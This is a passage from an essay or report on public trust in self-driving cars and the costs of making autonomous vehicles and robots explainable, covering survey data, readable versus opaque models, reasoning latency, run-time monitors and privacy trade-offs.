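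Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons fear job losses most. Better transparency would not address that fear, since explaining why a car braked would not reassure someone who drives a taxi for a living.

*More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported on 1 October that people in the United States may be warming to self-driving cars, but many are not ready to give up control completely. British drivers are similarly reluctant. In a survey of more than 1,000 of them, 73% would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems, and 54% would not use a fully self-driving car (Huseyin, 2025, *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*).

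*Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reports that Texans favour self-driving vehicles in principle, but would like companies to meet stricter safety standards and show more accountability. Lack of explanation is not among the main reasons in any of these reports. Accountability comes closest, but people who want it may be satisfied if investigators, rather than every passenger, have the explanation.

YouGov asked 1,002 Americans about driverless taxis in August 2025, and YouGov put similar questions to 1,000 Britons that October.

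| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Trust them a great deal or a fair amount | 22% | 17% |
| Trust them not very much or not at all | 74% | 79% |
| Comfortable riding in any conditions | 11% | 12% |
| Comfortable only in good weather | 29% | 22% |
| Not comfortable in any conditions | 53% | 59% |
| Would choose a human driver at the same price and convenience | 78% | 85% |

About 40% of the Americans would be comfortable riding in at least some weather, nearly twice the share who said they trusted the taxis, so some people are evidently willing to ride in a car they would not say they trust. The 29% who would ride only in good weather resemble the selective rider who takes over in fog, and they set that limit without being given an explanation.

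The pattern extends beyond these two countries. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, where on average 57% were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI, so most of the variation was among people within the same country. The interviews took place between late 2022 and early 2026, before robotaxis reached many of these places, and the question covered people's comfort but not their reasons.

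YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars, yet tend to believe that the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Safety alone therefore does not explain their discomfort. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reports that most would be comfortable on self-driving trains and the Underground, especially with a member of staff on board. A staff member can help passengers and perhaps intervene, but does not explain the software's decisions.

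People also want human oversight of AI in medicine. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 60% of whom were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Americans were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative work if a person reviewed it. A reviewer needs some way to examine the AI's work, so this preference indirectly supports the case for inspection by experts.

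The public may care more about who builds a system than about how well it explains itself. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which Vienna residents used a digital tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking profit, and a robotaxi firm cannot gain that advantage by improving its display.

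A good crash record does not guarantee trust either. In Los Angeles County, most people remain sceptical of robotaxis' safety, although robotaxis have a much lower crash rate there than human drivers. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of the 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used such a service, so few could draw on recent experience as passengers. Willingness to use a service can also grow while opinion of it worsens. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while the share who would consider using it grew faster.

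A survey of people's main worries will miss a condition they take for granted, as many do with food inspection. To test whether explainability is such a condition for robotaxis, a pollster could tell half the respondents that the manufacturer can find out why any crash happened and the other half that it cannot, then ask both groups whether they would accept the cars on their street.

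## What explainability costs in performance

A manufacturer that wants to find the cause of every crash has to build cars that record the reasons for their decisions in a form people can read. This may make the cars less accurate, slower to react or more expensive to develop, and the recorded reasons may expose private information. These drawbacks have different causes, and a design can have one without the others, although people often describe them as a single trade-off between explainability and performance.

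### Accuracy on tables of data

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart that showed more accurate methods as less explainable. Rudin points out that the chart has no units on its axes and did not come from any data.

Rudin denies that readable models generally predict worse on structured data, that is, tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. For example, an algorithm called CORELS produced a three-rule alternative to COMPAS, the commercial risk score used in US courts. It predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain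 mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. A designer who raises λ gets a shorter list and can see how much accuracy she has given up.

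Interpreting a model can also help people make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought much larger gains. A network that examined X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the image, which described the equipment and not the patient. Such a network can perform well in one hospital and worse in another.

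Agarwal, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, shows within a formal framework that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer. This theoretical result supports the view that simpler models perform worse, but it is compatible with Rudin's experience, because the improvement may be tiny and engineers may not be able to find it with the data they have.

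The size of the difference in practice depends on the measure used. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained three kinds of opaque model and four kinds of readable model on two public datasets. The models predicted which Portuguese students would fail and which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. The researchers assumed that officials could tutor only a quarter of the students and inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured precision within the quarter each model ranked highest.

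| Task and measure | Best opaque model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, all predictions | 89% correct | 88% correct |
| Students, top quarter | 77% precision | 77% precision |
| Houses, all predictions | 89% correct | 88% correct |
| Houses, top quarter | 85% precision | 78% precision |

Of every 100 houses that the models flagged in the top quarter, the best opaque model got about seven more right. Overall accuracy hides this difference because it gives equal weight to houses that no assessor would visit. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. These reports would show how much performance would be lost by using a readable model in each case, provided they use the measure that matters for the decision.

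Bell and colleagues also asked 336 people who worked in education or property to predict a model's output and to name its most important factor. On average, they did about equally well with opaque and readable models. When they saw a decision tree, they often named the factor at the top, whether or not it mattered most.

This does not show that opaque models are as explainable as readable ones. All participants first saw a ranking of the model's factors, so they could name the most important one without understanding the calculation. This part of the study also used a different opaque model from the one that did best in the housing test. The model it used had a precision of 78% in that test, the same as the decision tree. Being able to guess what a model will do is also of limited use to an investigator who has to trace how it went wrong.

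### From tables to streets

A camera image consists of brightness values, none of which identifies a pedestrian on its own. Rudin accepts that neural networks are far better than older methods at vision, but argues that designers can make them more readable. A prototype network for identifying birds stores parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new picture with them and adds up the weighted similarities. Because the network calculates its answer from these similarities, they show a user how it reached that answer without a post-hoc explanation. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, though they are harder to train.

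The user can see which stored head the network matched with the new one, but not which features made the two similar, because the network learned its measure of similarity. A bigger limitation is that a bird classifier only has to produce a label, while a car must estimate distances and speeds and make predictions many times a second, and every action changes what it sees next. The bird results therefore give little reason to expect that a readable driving network would perform as well as an opaque one.

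Tang and colleagues list results for many driving methods but warn against ranking them, since the studies used different data and measures. Comparisons within single studies are more useful. AutoDrive-R², a model that criticises and revises its written reasoning before it plans, produced paths averaging 0.19 metres from the human driver's, compared with 1.45 metres for its base model. Additional training probably explains part of the gain. When Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for consistent explanations, its paths moved slightly further from the human driver's. On this evidence, written reasons can come with better or slightly worse driving.

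### Thirty boxes and two shelves

A system can have all the knowledge needed for a correct answer and still take too long to derive it. Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that correct reasoning becomes dramatically harder as the language used to represent knowledge becomes more expressive (able to state more kinds of things).

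Reasoning can take much longer when facts contain the word "or". If a warehouse robot knows only that a box is on shelf A or shelf B, its program may have to consider both cases to work out what follows. With 30 such boxes there are 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion, a count that Brachman and Levesque (2005) also use in their teaching slides. At a million combinations a second, checking them all would take 18 minutes. With 40 boxes it would take almost 13 days. Reasoning programs have shortcuts that skip most combinations in many practical problems, but nobody knows one that always works.

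Fast languages avoid the problem by leaving out such statements. If every rule has the form "if these facts hold, then this one does too", a program can add conclusions one by one without considering alternative cases. The rules that sent the tray robot to another compartment had this form. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, warned that the computation needed for reasoning is "perilously sensitive to small changes" in the language. An engineer who adds one convenient kind of statement may therefore lose the guarantee of a quick answer.

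OWL 2, the current version of the Web Ontology Language, has three restricted forms called profiles. EL suits very large vocabularies, QL suits queries over large databases, and RL suits systems that run on if-then rules.

| Statement | EL | QL | RL | Full OWL 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every gripper has a motor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A gripper holds at most one object | No | No | Yes | Yes |
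| This box is on shelf A or shelf B | No | No | No | Yes |

In each profile, the time a program needs to check an ontology for contradictions grows no faster than a fixed power of the ontology's size, a guarantee the full language lacks. In a profile, an engineer could still record two "possible locations" for the box, but if the robot then found shelf A empty, the program could not conclude that the box was on shelf B.

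According to Aguado and colleagues, the IEEE's core ontology for robotics uses such a restricted language that it supports only simple classification queries. It builds on a much richer ontology, SUMO, but can reuse only SUMO's hierarchy of terms, not the logical formulas that describe how things behave. This restriction limits what a robot can explain as well as what it can work out.

Rezende Silva and colleagues had a different reason to avoid OWL for ROSA, their knowledge base for self-adapting robots. Some of its relations link as many as five things, and they thought that breaking these into pairs for OWL would make the model harder to understand.

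### Reaction times in the water

Rezende Silva and colleagues measured how long their simulated underwater robot took to react to a change. They compared ROSA with the behaviour tree and with Metacontrol, the UX-1's approach.

| Event | Behaviour tree | Metacontrol | ROSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thruster fails | 0.08 s | 1.55 s | 1.24 s |
| Water visibility changes | 0.10 s | 0.82 s | 1.57 s |
| Battery runs low | 1.09 s | Not tested | 2.50 s |

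The times probably include messages between programs as well as logical reasoning, so they are best read as the overhead of the whole approach. In the basic mission, the delays made no clear difference to how much pipeline the robot inspected. In a harder version that also required recharging, the robot inspected an average of 19.0 metres with ROSA and 20.9 metres with the behaviour tree. This 9% shortfall is unlikely to be chance, given 100 runs of each system, although Rezende Silva and colleagues call the systems' performance similar.

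A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 17 metres in the time ROSA took to react to the failed thruster, and about one metre in the time the behaviour tree took.

### Thinking for ninety metres

Explaining a decision need not delay a car's response, because a program can assemble the explanation from the log after the car has braked. The delay arises when the car has to wait for the reasoning before it acts, and at 50 kilometres an hour it travels 14 metres for every second it waits. Written reasons can influence an action only if the model writes them first, so the reasons most likely to be faithful are also the ones that delay the car's response.

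Tang and colleagues compared a driving model that wrote out its reasoning with OneVL, a model trained to encode similar information in six hidden sets of numbers instead. The first model took 6.58 seconds to produce a plan, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel 91 metres. OneVL took 4.46 seconds, or 62 metres, and scored slightly higher for its driving (88.84 against 88.29). Faster hardware would shorten both times, but they are far longer than the tenth of a second that Sifakis and Harel suggest for one cycle of safe driving.

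Many recent driving models therefore produce less written reasoning, or none. Some learn from it during training but don't generate it while driving. Others, such as AdaThinkDrive, use it only for scenes that seem to need it. A third group predicts images of the upcoming scene or simulates it in internal numerical representations. Language is still the most common form of reasoning in Tang and colleagues' survey, but the alternatives have grown quickly since 2025.

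A person can read a sentence or look at a predicted picture, but needs another program to interpret hidden numbers, and that program's explanation is post-hoc. Tang and colleagues suggest that future systems may need a compact representation for control and a faithful, readable one for monitoring. Engineers would then have to show that the readable version matches the one that controls the car. If a model switches off its text for routine scenes and mistakes a dangerous scene for a routine one, it will leave no written reason for the decision that investigators most want to examine.

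The usual way to accommodate slow reasoning is to keep it out of the fast control loop. Sifakis and Harel describe a three-level hierarchy. The lowest level keeps the car on its path and away from obstacles under strict time limits, the middle one handles manoeuvres such as overtaking, and the highest plans the route. A slow reasoner could decide 200 metres before a junction to turn left, and leave the braking to a fast controller. Decisions at different levels must be compatible, however, because a manoeuvre may require acceleration just when the lowest level needs to slow the car. Sifakis and Harel knew of no full application of the best-known architecture of this type beyond modest demonstrations.

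Engineers can also do the reasoning before the mission starts. For a robot with eight thrusters, a program could work out how to respond to each of the eight single-thruster failures and 28 two-thruster failures, and store each response with the reasons for it. During the mission, the robot would only have to look them up. This works while the list of possible events is short.

### Writing it all down

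Someone has to write the knowledge that a readable system uses, but this is not always more work than the alternative. For the basic underwater mission, Rezende Silva and colleagues needed 30 elements to describe the adaptations in ROSA and 57 with a behaviour tree. When they added the battery, the totals rose to 38 and 72. They concede that these counts do not measure how difficult each element is to write. The behaviour tree also mixes the steps of the mission with the reactions to faults, so a change to one often requires changes to the other.

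They also estimate how the work grows. Under simplifying assumptions, each action a robot can perform needs at least

10 + 6*s* + 3*p*

elements, where *s* is the number of alternative sets of components and *p* the number of alternative settings. A robot with 20 actions, each with two alternative sets and three alternative settings, would need 620. This is manageable, but the formula leaves out the work of establishing what is true. ROSA's model lets the robot search from its greatest height only if the measured visibility is above 3.25, and somebody has to find the right threshold. Engineers also have to write new monitoring programs for each application.

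Better algorithms can do part of this work. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months building a scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the points. An algorithm called RiskSLIM can now find the best or nearly the best system within minutes if the number of variables is moderate. Rudin thinks the extra effort is worthwhile wherever a flawed model could do serious harm, but admits that many organisations lack analysts with the necessary training.

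Designers will still miss some situations, however much effort they make. Sifakis and Harel cite a study that lists 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. Any two might occur together, which gives 15,400 pairs. Correct rules can also fail in combination. If four cars reach a four-way stop at the same time and each strictly gives way to the next, none will ever move.

Learned systems have a different kind of gap. Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A single written fact, that traffic lights do not hang in the sky, would have prevented this error, but an engineer would probably think to write it down only after hearing about the error.

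### What an explanation gives away

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. They use the example of RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear that has cameras for eyes, recognises faces and holds conversations through an online service. Suppose a visitor asks why it has started to sing, and it replies that the child was crying in bed last night. Even if the answer is true, it reveals something the visitor had no right to know.

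A risk assessment of the toy found that it protected personal data poorly and kept no log, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. Adding a recorder solves the second problem but creates more data about a child for the company to protect. Designers can reduce the conflict by giving different people different answers. An investigator might receive the full log, while the visitor hears only that the bear is trying to cheer someone up.

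Winfield and colleagues note that secrecy is often the first line of defence in security, and a detailed explanation could help an attacker find out what a robot fails to recognise. A related worry is that people will game a system once they know how it works. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since if a credit score really measures creditworthiness, people can raise their score only by becoming more creditworthy.

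That reply is less convincing for robots. A delivery robot that stops whenever someone comes within a metre is well designed, but a thief can use that rule to stop it. Keeping the rule secret would not help much, because the thief could discover it by watching the robot for a few minutes.

Some of the resistance to disclosure is commercial. Rudin believes that COMPAS would be a readable model if its owner published it, but the owner would then have little left to sell. Publishing the model would not change how well it predicts. Neither Rudin nor Winfield and colleagues measure how much disclosure weakens security or privacy in practice.

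### Learned perception, written decisions

The hybrid design that Sifakis and Harel favour may lose accuracy when learned perception passes information to the written decision rules. A list of objects with their positions and speeds contains only the kinds of information that engineers chose to include. If it doesn't record where a pedestrian is looking, the planner cannot take her gaze into account, even if it is the best sign that she is about to step out. An end-to-end network could learn to use this clue without engineers specifying it, but nobody could look up afterwards whether it had.

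Another hybrid, called run-time assurance, leaves the opaque system in control most of the time. A simpler monitor program checks the system's output against a few essential properties, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. If the output violates one, a switch transfers control to a trusted controller and returns it when the problem is over. Engineers do not have to understand the opaque system to use this design, so they can keep whatever accuracy that system offers.

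The monitor has to act early enough for the trusted controller to succeed, which reduces performance. If this controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, or nearly 21 with one cycle of delay. The network might be able to stop safely in 14 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared. Whenever it plans to brake that late, the monitor will override it, although the car would have stopped in time. Passengers would experience this as unnecessary braking.

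Run-time assurance also explains only part of the behaviour. The monitor's log records the exact reason for each takeover but not why the network came so close to the obstacle. Similarly, the agent on the nuclear inspection robot could not explain why the navigation program kept steering towards walls.

### End-to-end driving on public roads

In 2023 Sifakis and Harel called the lack of explainability a key barrier to using end-to-end learning in critical systems, and predicted that people would be unlikely to accept such systems. They named Waymo and Nvidia as developers of solutions based solely on machine learning. Waymo's service in 14 cities shows that people accept cars with large learned parts. It would refute the prediction if Waymo's cars relied solely on machine learning, but that is doubtful because they drive only on roads that the company has mapped in advance, and detailed maps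 are among the explicit knowledge that Sifakis and Harel want in a hybrid system.

Tesla is a closer test. The company has described its driver-assistance software as end-to-end since 2024, and many customers use it on public roads, where they must supervise it. In June 2025 Tesla also began carrying paying passengers in Austin, at first with an employee in the car. A mistake in either use could kill someone, so the lack of explanations has not kept end-to-end learning out of critical applications. Human supervision makes this weaker evidence than a fully driverless service would be.

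Sifakis and Harel also argue that nobody can rigorously validate an end-to-end system, regardless of its sales or ride numbers. But they doubt that engineers will achieve the confidence expected of aircraft, about one failure in a billion hours, for autonomous systems of any design. The learned part of a hybrid would be as uncertain as before.

### When an explicit model improves performance

Explicit knowledge can also make a system perform better. The underwater robot found its pipeline in about half the time when it could adapt to faults and murky water, although the behaviour tree helped it just as much. A model should have a greater advantage when a fault affects what the robot ought to do next as well as how it does it.

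Rezende Silva and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that can take a short corridor with obstacles or a longer, clear route. Only one combination of sensor and positioning software is accurate enough for the obstacles. If that sensor fails, a program that handled faults separately from routes might switch to the laser scanner and continue into the short corridor. ROSA's model links each route to the equipment it requires, so the vehicle would switch sensors and take the longer route. An operator could use the same entries in the model to see why the vehicle changed route. The researchers modelled this case but did not run it.

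The clearest gain in driving comes from Cercola and colleagues, who prevented collisions in simulation by making Alpamayo-1.5's planner account for an obstacle's exact position. An engineer could also read and check that position, although the researchers had to supply it themselves.
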